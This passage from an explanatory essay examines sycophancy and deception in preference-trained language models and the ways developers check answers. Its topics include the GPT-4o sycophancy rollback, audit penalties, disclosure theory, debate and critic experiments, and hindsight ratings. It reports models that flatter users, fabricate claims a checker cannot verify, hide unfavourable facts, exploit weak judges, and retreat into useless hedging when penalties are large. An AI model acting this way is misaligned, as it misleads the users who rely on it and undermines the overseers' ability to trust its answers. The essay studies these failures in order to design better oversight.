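El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen on social media. That increase is about three percentage points, and Llama's disinformation rate there fell. Most of the rates rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but the effects are far smaller than those in the simulated shop.

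Some difference is expected because the optimisation was weak. If training keeps the winner of each pair, false messages can at most double their share of the training data, even if they always win. Qwen's disinformation on social media more than doubled, so the model must have learned something more general than the proportion of false messages in its data. It may have learned to favour specific details. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people died.

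El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the people preferred the trained Llama's description in 56.2% of cases. So the gain from training the model to please simulated customers carried over to real people. The test didn't measure whether people could spot the misrepresentations in the descriptions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update. In its longer account, OpenAI says the new reward signal based on users' clicks was one of several changes in the release. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

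OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results from users.

The user trial couldn't have provided an independent warning because it measured whether users liked the answers, which the new signal also rewarded. The expert testers noticed more because they were judging something else. A developer who wants to detect drift therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the same approval as the reward.

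OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that evening and began restoring the old version on Monday. The response was quick, but users could recognise the behaviour OpenAI described, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions, in their own conversations. Users who had been falsely reassured about their medicines would not yet have noticed anything to complain about.

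The episode is suggestive but weak evidence for the theory. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish any measurement of how often the model's answers were false. The company also found that users' memory settings made sycophancy worse in some cases. Its account does support the idea that the balance between rewards matters, since the approval signal did harm by weakening the influence of a better one.

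### What current assistants do

Interest in sycophancy as a product of preference training largely began with a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. In comparisons that Anthropic had collected, they found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that they also found that optimising against models of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. The reward-gap measurements described earlier are consistent with these findings. But when Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead people, they used a prompt that told it to deceive them. Partly for this reason, Wen and colleagues ran a study without such a prompt.

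But the earlier results for open models suggest that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy. Across the three models and three tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. As expected, the chosen answers in the preference data activated an internal representation of sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning, and those were about as sycophantic on average.

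OLMo 3's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its last stage of training, more than in any other stage, even though that stage used rewards that a program could verify. Checking answers in mathematics or code evidently didn't stop the model from becoming more agreeable about politics and philosophy. Approval may also influence models indirectly. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the smaller models may have inherited some effects of that training.

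Post-training (everything after the initial training on text) does seem to cause one kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested 13 versions of open models. Even those with only initial training were influenced by a claim in the question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, the models with only initial training largely kept it, while every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones. This looks more like compliance than learning, because a rational adviser would change its mind less when it had better evidence.

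*FIGS* (2026) ran eight current commercial assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, through 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, and found that they were still often sycophantic by default. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so tests that use a single question and answer will miss most of them, as will raters who judge only the opening exchange.

A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. It also made them colder, and they failed more often to acknowledge feelings when that was appropriate. The improvement came without retraining, which suggests that the models can often identify the more accurate answer even when they don't give it by default.

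Sycophancy does not consistently fall from one model generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose modestly from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

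Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment tested how sycophantic advice affects people's decisions. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. People who had started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who hadn't used the chatbot, although most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Chatbot users' accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a correct answer.

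Cheap-talk theory predicts this for readers who know that the adviser is biased, because they discount the agreement and keep the information. A chatbot made more sycophantic than people were used to brought them together less, as the theory predicts if users allow for the usual amount of flattery and can't tell that this chatbot flatters more. Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. If raters feel the same way, an approval reward would favour some flattery but penalise too much.

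The results were less favourable for people who used AI tools less than once a week, whose choices converged less, perhaps because they were more credulous. The experiment also measured slanted advice more than false statements. Users can allow for slant because they know which way they were leaning, but they couldn't work out how long to wait between an aspirin and an ibuprofen from knowing that an assistant tends to agree with them.

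## Audits, evidence and delayed feedback

In the toy model of approval, checking one answer in six removes the advantage of the falsely reassuring answer about aspirin and ibuprofen. But even at that rate, checking takes a lot of time. If a pharmacist needs five minutes per answer, checking a sixth of 100,000 training answers takes about 1,390 hours. Much of the economics of checking is about how to get the same effect with less work.

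### Penalties for falsehoods that a check catches

In the toy model, a false answer that failed a check earned 0, like any other rejected answer. Suppose the developer now runs *audits*, in which experts check a random sample of answers, and gives every falsehood they catch a reward of −L. The average rewards become

true answer: v + (1 − v) · p_T

false answer: (1 − v) · p_F − v · L.

As before, v is the share of answers checked, and raters who don't check approve a share p_T of true answers and p_F of false ones. With D = p_F − p_T, the reward gap is (1 − v) · D − v · (1 + L), so falsehood earns more exactly when

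v < D / (1 + L + D).

When D is 0.2, a penalty of 4 lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 3.8% and the pharmacist's work from 1,390 hours to about 320. The penalty can also make training reduce the share of false answers instead of increasing it. If 30% of the starting model's answers are false, the optimisation strength is 10 and experts check 5% of answers, training raises the false share to 63% without a penalty and lowers it to 19% with a penalty of 4.

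If only one answer in a thousand were checked, the penalty for a false answer would have to be about 199. Truthful answers would still earn more reward on average, but a model learns only from the penalties it receives, and a training run with 5,000 false answers would include about five penalties.

### Audits that make mistakes

Suppose that an audit gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the answer is true or false. The reward gap is then

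(1 − v) · D − v · (1 + L) · (1 − 2e).

Expert errors multiply the deterrent by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. If experts are wrong 10% of the time, the deterrent falls by a fifth, and the threshold with L = 4 rises from 3.8% to 4.8%. If they are wrong half the time, the deterrent disappears.

A modest increase in checking makes up for the lost deterrence, but mistaken audits also penalise true answers. A model can avoid this risk with a *hedge*, an answer so vague that no check can contradict it, such as "It depends on your circumstances, so ask a professional." The cautious answer about aspirin isn't a hedge, because an auditor can compare its figures of 30 minutes and 8 hours with the FDA's. The table assumes that experts check 10% of answers and are wrong 10% of the time, and that raters approve hedges 60% of the time.

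| Penalty L | True answer | False answer | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.60 | −0.26 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.52 | −0.98 | 0.60 |

The true answer earns the highest reward only if the penalty is between 1.25 and 12. Below that range, the model learns to give the false all-clear. Above it, the model learns to say nothing useful, so a developer who keeps raising the penalty because falsehoods are dangerous will eventually train an assistant that refuses to mention the 8-hour wait.

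Real auditors also miss some kinds of falsehood much more often than others, and training favours the kinds they miss, just as it favours the kinds of agreement that an imperfect detector misses. If auditors check 10% of answers, the penalty is 4 and no true answers are wrongly penalised, a falsehood that auditors miss more than 64% of the time still earns more reward than the truth.

### Why checkers stop checking

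The threshold formula takes the audit rate as given, but somebody has to keep paying for the audits. Game theorists study this problem as an *inspection game*. Suppose a check costs the checker 1 and catching a falsehood is worth 20. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of answers are false. If every answer is true, the checker saves money by stopping, but false answers are then rewarded more and become more common.

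In equilibrium, 5% of answers are false, the rate at which the checker gains nothing by checking more or less. With D = 0.2 and L = 4, the checker audits 3.8% of answers, which makes true and false answers earn the same on average. Training might never settle at these rates, because each side reacts to the other's past behaviour. Falsehood and checking could instead rise and fall in turn, as reassurance and warnings did in the earlier example of raters who adjust too late.

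A larger penalty doesn't reduce falsehood in this equilibrium. Raising the penalty L from 4 to 9 lets the checker cut audits from 3.8% to 2.0% of answers, but 5% of answers are still false because that share depends only on the checker's own costs and benefits. Lowering the cost of a check from 1 to 0.2 would reduce the share to 1%.

The checker can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If the developer holds the rate at 4%, false answers always earn less than true ones, and enough training makes them rare. If the 20 is the harm from an uncaught falsehood, the checker loses an average of 1 per answer in equilibrium, but only about 0.04 with the fixed rate once falsehoods have gone. However, auditors then find almost no falsehoods, so the audits look wasteful to a manager seeking savings, even though they keep answers truthful.

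Users are even less likely to commit to checking, because a user who checks an answer and reports a mistake does the work, while everyone who uses the next version benefits. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a related problem in which people who each have sensible reasons to rely on AI together erode the standards they share. Hila suggests that institutions can counter this by setting norms that bind individual users.

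### Evidence and silence

An adviser can make an answer easier to check by supplying evidence, such as a link to the FDA's page. Two papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, show that when evidence can be supplied, an adviser can be led to disclose everything they know, even if their interests are opposed to the listener's. This result assumes that the adviser can withhold evidence but not fake it.

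Suppose every used-car seller has an inspector's report that scores the car from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. If buyers assumed that any car with an undisclosed score was worth the average, 50, every seller with a score above 50 would show the report. The remaining cars would then average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 would show theirs as well. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the worst car is left, and buyers can infer its score from the seller's silence.

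Unravelling fails if buyers don't know whether the seller has a report, as Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Some silent sellers then have nothing to show, and sellers with bad reports can hide among them. If t is the lowest score that a seller would reveal and h is the share of sellers who have a report, t must equal the average score of silent sellers' cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives

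h · t² + 2(1 − h) · t − (1 − h) = 0.

When half of sellers have a report, those with scores below 41 hide it. Even when 90% have one, those below 24 do.

If an assistant's answer cites no study of a drug combination, the reader often can't tell whether the assistant found nothing or found something that would have made the answer less welcome. A log of its searches would help by showing what it found, although the credence-goods experiments suggest that seeing what a seller did is weak protection on its own. Even with a log, an assistant could still learn not to search where it might find bad news.

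The argument also assumes that the reader is suspicious of omissions. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which senders often withheld unfavourable information and receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. A credulous rater gives a selective answer full credit, so training gives the assistant no incentive to add the missing facts.

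### Which claim to check

A rater with time for one check can pick a claim at random or let the assistant point to the best evidence. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out which is better, using a model in which a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. The right decision depends on two facts that the speaker knows, but the listener can check only one of them.

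In one of their examples, each fact has a strength that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept the request if the two strengths add up to at least 1. If she always checks the first fact and accepts when its strength is at least 1/2, she makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. She does better if she lets the speaker choose which fact she checks and accepts only if its strength is at least 2/3. Her error rate then falls to 1/6, or about 17%, the lowest any rule can achieve.

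The higher standard makes up for the speaker's freedom to choose which fact to show. The listener doesn't need to commit to this standard in advance. If the speaker always presents his stronger fact and its strength is 0.6, the weaker one is equally likely to be anything below 0.6. The request then deserves acceptance only a third of the time, so she is right to reject it.

Letting the assistant choose which claim the rater checks works badly if every claim has to be true. Suppose the advice about aspirin depends on two claims, one about timing and one about coated tablets, and a mistake in either could hurt the user. An assistant that got one wrong would point the rater to the other, and the check would miss the error. A rater who picks one of the two claims at random would catch a single error half the time.

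Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can avoid this trade-off. If both claims are true in one answer, only the first is true in a second, and only the second is true in a third, the rater's probabilities of misjudging the three answers must add up to at least 1. This is because any check of one claim that leads her to accept the fully true answer could also lead her to accept an answer in which that claim is true but the other is false. If she checks one claim at random, she always accepts the fully true answer and wrongly accepts each of the others half of the time, so the total is exactly 1. The problem gets worse in long answers, since one random check finds a single error among ten claims only 10% of the time.

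### Language models that face partial checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how language models behave when a receiver can check some claims but not others. In its game, MixTalk, a sender describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car with 12 or 24 features. The receiver has tools for checking half of the features but can run only a few checks before estimating every feature. The sender receives a small penalty for each claim and loses its whole reward for persuasion if a reliable check contradicts one.

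Five models played both roles against each other. The table shows how far senders' claims were from the truth in the 12-feature games, weighted by each feature's importance, and how well senders did across all games.

| Sender | Misstatement, checkable features | Misstatement, uncheckable features | Average payoff, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
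| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Three of the five misstated uncheckable features more than checkable ones, as the theory suggests. The two most successful senders were among the least truthful, and GPT-4.1 mini, which misstated nothing, came second to last. But lying about checkable features could backfire. Kimi did well by fabricating in the 12-feature games, but less well in the 24-feature games, where receivers caught it more often.

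Mahmud and colleagues also changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks, Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of any feature Grok mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared, but Grok left out the unfavourable features. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule. If these results hold for other models, a developer who checks only what an answer states should expect training to replace false claims with omissions.

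Receivers could also check too much. In the 12-feature games, GPT-4.1 mini judged the features about as accurately as the other receivers but spent two to four times as much on checks, and its average payoff was negative. Giving the Grok receiver statistics on which features the best receivers had checked, and a spending limit, cut its checking costs by up to 19% without making its judgements worse.

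*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studied random spot checks in another experiment with prompted models. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed financial positions, and another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader could attach claims in a fixed format, for instance about the purpose of a trade or whether its risk was within the limit. With some probability, the manager checked one to four of these claims against the true figures.

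All of the borderline proposals were within the limits, but the manager approved at most about 9% of them without claims and more than 96% with claims. The difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because the manager had instructions to reject unclear proposals that came without checkable claims.

Bańka and Chudziak also report that spot checks deter lying, but their own formula suggests that deterrence didn't cause the low rate of unsafe approvals. When audits took place 30% of the time, 0.6% of approvals were unsafe if the audit checked one random claim and 1.0% if it checked all four. If an unsafe approval is worth V to the trader, the penalty for getting caught is L, and honest and false claims are equally easy to write, lying is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches V / (V + L). This threshold is 1/3 in their standard case and 2/3 in the one designed to tempt the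 trader. With audits 30% of the time, the chance of detection can't exceed 30%, so the trader should have lied in both cases. Yet unsafe proposals made up at most 0.4% of approvals in either case, and in the main runs they stayed below 1% even without audits.

The trader apparently wasn't trying very hard to cheat. Single-claim audits never found a problem, while 26% of full audits did. A model that had learned in training to exploit the manager might do much better against spot checks.

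### Tests and proof checkers

When a program can compute the reward, as it can for code with tests, developers can practically check every answer. In mathematics they can use a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules, however convincing the proof looks. In the toy model this amounts to setting v to 1, so plausibility adds nothing to the reward.

However, an automatic reward is only as reliable as the check it uses. The models that learned to write misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had an automatic reward, but it covered only the two easiest tests. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement captures the original question, and that person could miss a plausible mistranslation.

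Advice can also be partly checked. A program could compare the waiting times in an answer about aspirin with the FDA's figures. But an answer can have the right figures and omit the warning about coated tablets, so the program would also need a list of what a good answer includes. A pharmacist could write that list in perhaps half an hour, which is slow for one answer but reasonable for training, where a model may produce hundreds of answers to the same question and a program can check them all against the list. Matching free text to the list usually requires another language model, which reintroduces some of the errors of a fallible auditor.

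OLMo 3 agreed more with users' opinions after the kind of training that rewards a model for correct proofs. This gives developers little reason to hope that such training will also make a model more truthful about medicine.

### Scores that make "I don't know" worthwhile

Grading that is always accurate can still encourage guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication. Web search doesn't remove the incentive,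 because a model that finds nothing still scores higher on average by guessing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and score accordingly. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t / (1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point. It costs 3 with a threshold of 75%, and 9 with 90%. Many human exams have used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

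In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how such scores would affect a developer's choices. They gave four leading models from late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the answers disagree. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the average score when the question includes a stated penalty of 1 for mistakes.

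| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalised score | Penalised score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors and improved the penalised score in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

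The models' overconfidence limits what the scoring rule can do by itself, since a model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time will keep answering. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model on these scores, so it is unclear how far training would correct the overconfidence. They acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone asking about heart medication wants a higher threshold than someone asking about a film, and the model would have to infer this.

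The rule also assumes that someone grades every answer. If experts audit only some answers, rater approval can outweigh the penalty for wrong ones. Suppose that experts check 10% of answers and apply a penalty of 3, raters approve 80% of the confident answers that nobody checks, whether true or false, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 0.42 + 0.4p on average, so the model scores higher by answering even when it is sure to be wrong. The 75% threshold returns only if raters also approve "I don't know" 80% of the time when nobody checks. Users with sore backs who want a yes or no are unlikely to approve it that often.

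A developer could instead ignore approval for factual questions and base rewards only on the audited answers. The threshold then stays the same however few answers the experts check, but the model learns more slowly because most of its answers are neither rewarded nor penalized.

### Ratings after the outcome

People sometimes can't judge an answer when they read it but can judge what happened after they acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether these later judgments could replace expert checks, using a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rates the assistant as soon as the conversation ends. In their method, *hindsight simulation*, the customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product met the requirement, and then rates the assistant.

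An immediate rating depends on the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can make that prediction more favorable by lying. In hindsight simulation, a separate model produces the outcome without access to the conversation. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution may still persuade the customer to buy it, but it can't change whether the simulated television has 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulator is inaccurate, because the assistant's answer doesn't influence the simulator's errors.

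Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and outcomes for 10,000 training comparisons. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. The value of a choice is −1 if the product doesn't meet the person's requirement and 0 if the person buys nothing. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
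|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Yet their first ratings were about as high as those from people who used the truthful assistant, so a developer who collected only these ratings would have had no sign that one assistant was much worse. The similar ratings also suggest that, at least in this shop, people can be satisfied without being told falsehoods.

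The benefit of training on hindsight ratings carried over a little to other tasks. On a set of tests for fabricated claims, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. The sycophancy score was 0.685 for the original model, and it rose to 0.700 with immediate ratings but fell to 0.667 with hindsight ratings.

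The shop suits the method unusually well because a table lists every product's features, so checking the purchase shows whether the advice was right. For a question about taking aspirin with ibuprofen, the simulator would already have to include the interaction between them. If it instead reflected the common belief that the two drugs never interfere, its simulated patients would stay healthy, and raters would approve the false assurance that the combination is safe. Training would then reward the assistant for agreeing with the simulator's error, even though the assistant couldn't have caused it.

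Even an accurate simulator might not help if raters see one outcome at a time. Suppose the false advice raised a patient's yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. Over a year, only one in 200 simulated patients would have a heart attack because of the advice, and raters who saw the other 199 would have no reason to lower their ratings. Showing raters the risks instead would require the same medical knowledge as an expert check.

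Outcomes also show when an assistant was wrong to recommend something, but not when it was wrong to advise against it. In the shop experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. Likewise, if an assistant wrongly tells a patient never to take ibuprofen, the patient won't find out that it would have been safe. Developers who rely on outcomes alone may therefore train assistants to be too cautious, as large penalties and fallible auditors also do.

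## Using other models to test an answer

A pharmacist takes minutes to check an answer, while a second language model can read it in seconds and may know the timing rule for aspirin. But a rater who can't check the first model's claims usually can't check the second's either. A second opinion is therefore useful only if the second model has an incentive to expose false answers. Economists have studied when human advisers have this incentive.

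### What a second adviser adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study rival advisers who can withhold evidence but not fake it, like the used-car sellers. If a car scores 20 out of 100, its seller would hide the report from a credulous buyer, but a rival dealer with the same report would show it to her. If the car scores 80, the seller would show her the report himself. Either way, the buyer learns the score, even if she wouldn't have suspected that a seller who withholds a report is hiding a low one.

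Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition by saying that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some informed party wants it known. Two dealers who would share the profit from the sale don't meet this condition, because both would hide the score of 20. Milgrom and Roberts also point out that a sophisticated buyer who knows what the seller wants may not need a rival seller.

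The advisers often have no evidence to show. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision maker who hears two biased experts in turn. To apply their reasoning to the financial adviser who wants his client to put five percentage points too much in stocks, suppose a second adviser wants her to put in five points too little. The client follows the first adviser's figure unless the second, who has heard it, proposes one at least ten points lower.

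If the right share is 48% and the first adviser says so, the second gains nothing by objecting, because the resulting 38% would be as far from the 43% he wants as 48% is. If the first adviser says 53%, the second proposes 43% and gets it, which leaves the first worse off than if he had told the truth.

This rule fails near the bottom of the range. If the right share is 4% and the first adviser says 9%, the second would have to propose a negative share. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who each speak once can never reveal everything, although a further round of rebuttal can make full revelation possible when their biases are opposed. If both advisers want a share five points too high, the second has no reason to object to 53%. When advisers are biased in the same direction, the client never gains by consulting both instead of only the less biased one.

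Two advisers can do better when a question has several parts. Suppose the client must decide how much to put in stocks and how much to invest abroad. One adviser earns commission only on stocks and the other only on foreign investments, so she can ask each about the part in which he has no stake. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that a version of this works for almost any two biases, however large. It fails if both biases point the same way. For example, if both advisers earn commission only on stocks, neither has a reason to tell her the truth about stocks.

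Laboratory results are more mixed. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) confirmed that receivers can learn more from two senders than from one when the question has two parts. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Vespa and Wilson) found that senders exaggerated and usually revealed only part of what they knew, and that receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret their messages.

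### Debate and consultancy

Two copies of an assistant trained on the same approval reward resemble the two dealers who share a profit. But a developer can give them opposing interests by rewarding one copy for getting the other's answer rejected. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such a scheme, called *debate*, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks one, and the winner gets the reward. They hoped that debaters would find it easier to expose a false claim than to defend one.

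Hörner and Onuchic show that debate adds nothing to side-by-side rating when neither speaker can prove anything. Any advantage of debate must therefore come from something the judge can check, or from the judge reasoning less well than the judge in their model.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. In the standard version, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

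The early results for debate were encouraging. In the 2018 paper, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them. Later experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that when language models debated, model judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60%.

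In the story experiments, debaters could quote the text, and software marked the quotations that matched it. A judge who couldn't read the story could therefore be sure that those words were in it, though a debater could still choose a passage that misleads out of context. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when judges can see the passage. Much of the early gain may therefore have come from showing judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see. When Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, the gains over consultancy were smaller.

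### What human judges gain

More recent studies test whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6% of judgements went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after consultancy. Consultancy also more often increased people's confidence in answers that were wrong both before and after.

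In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five experiments on unfamiliar topics such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements (debate) or only one (consultancy), and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

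This is a modest success. The judges in the debate group started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and afterwards they were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy on those rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance.

Model judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Combining human judges' answers in a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges significantly improved theirs. When copies of similar models discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse,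 which suggests that copies of one model work poorly as a panel.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a format closer to ordinary training. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge, given the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The judge's score averages its performance on right and wrong solutions, so it can't do well by approving everything.

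The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score, points | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
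| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Since the same two pairs lacked both conditions, the experiment can't show which matters more.

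The critic's first message produced nearly all of the gain, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict, so a developer who only needs a reward for each answer could leave the rebuttals out. Rebuttal can be essential in Krishna and Morgan's theory, but their experts choose what to say strategically, whereas these models had not been trained to win.

In the successful pairs, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A similar effect in the toy model of approval would reduce the share of answers that raters have to check. If a critic lowered raters' approval of unchecked falsehoods from 90% to 82% and left approval of true answers at 70%, that share would fall from one in six to about one in nine. To get this effect for the aspirin advice, the critique would have to include the timing rule, and the rater would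 have to open the FDA's page to confirm it.

These experiments tested judges but did not train models on their verdicts. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that did. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters against a weaker model judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary training on a model's feedback. Opposed interests thus seem to reduce such exploitation, but both debaters can still gain by exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes.

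### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts others

*Peer prediction* scores a report by how much it helps to predict someone else's report, without anyone having to judge whether the report is true. Economists developed it to reward honest reports that nobody can verify, such as product reviews.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of a second model's answer, first without and then with the first model's answer. The first model's score is

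log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

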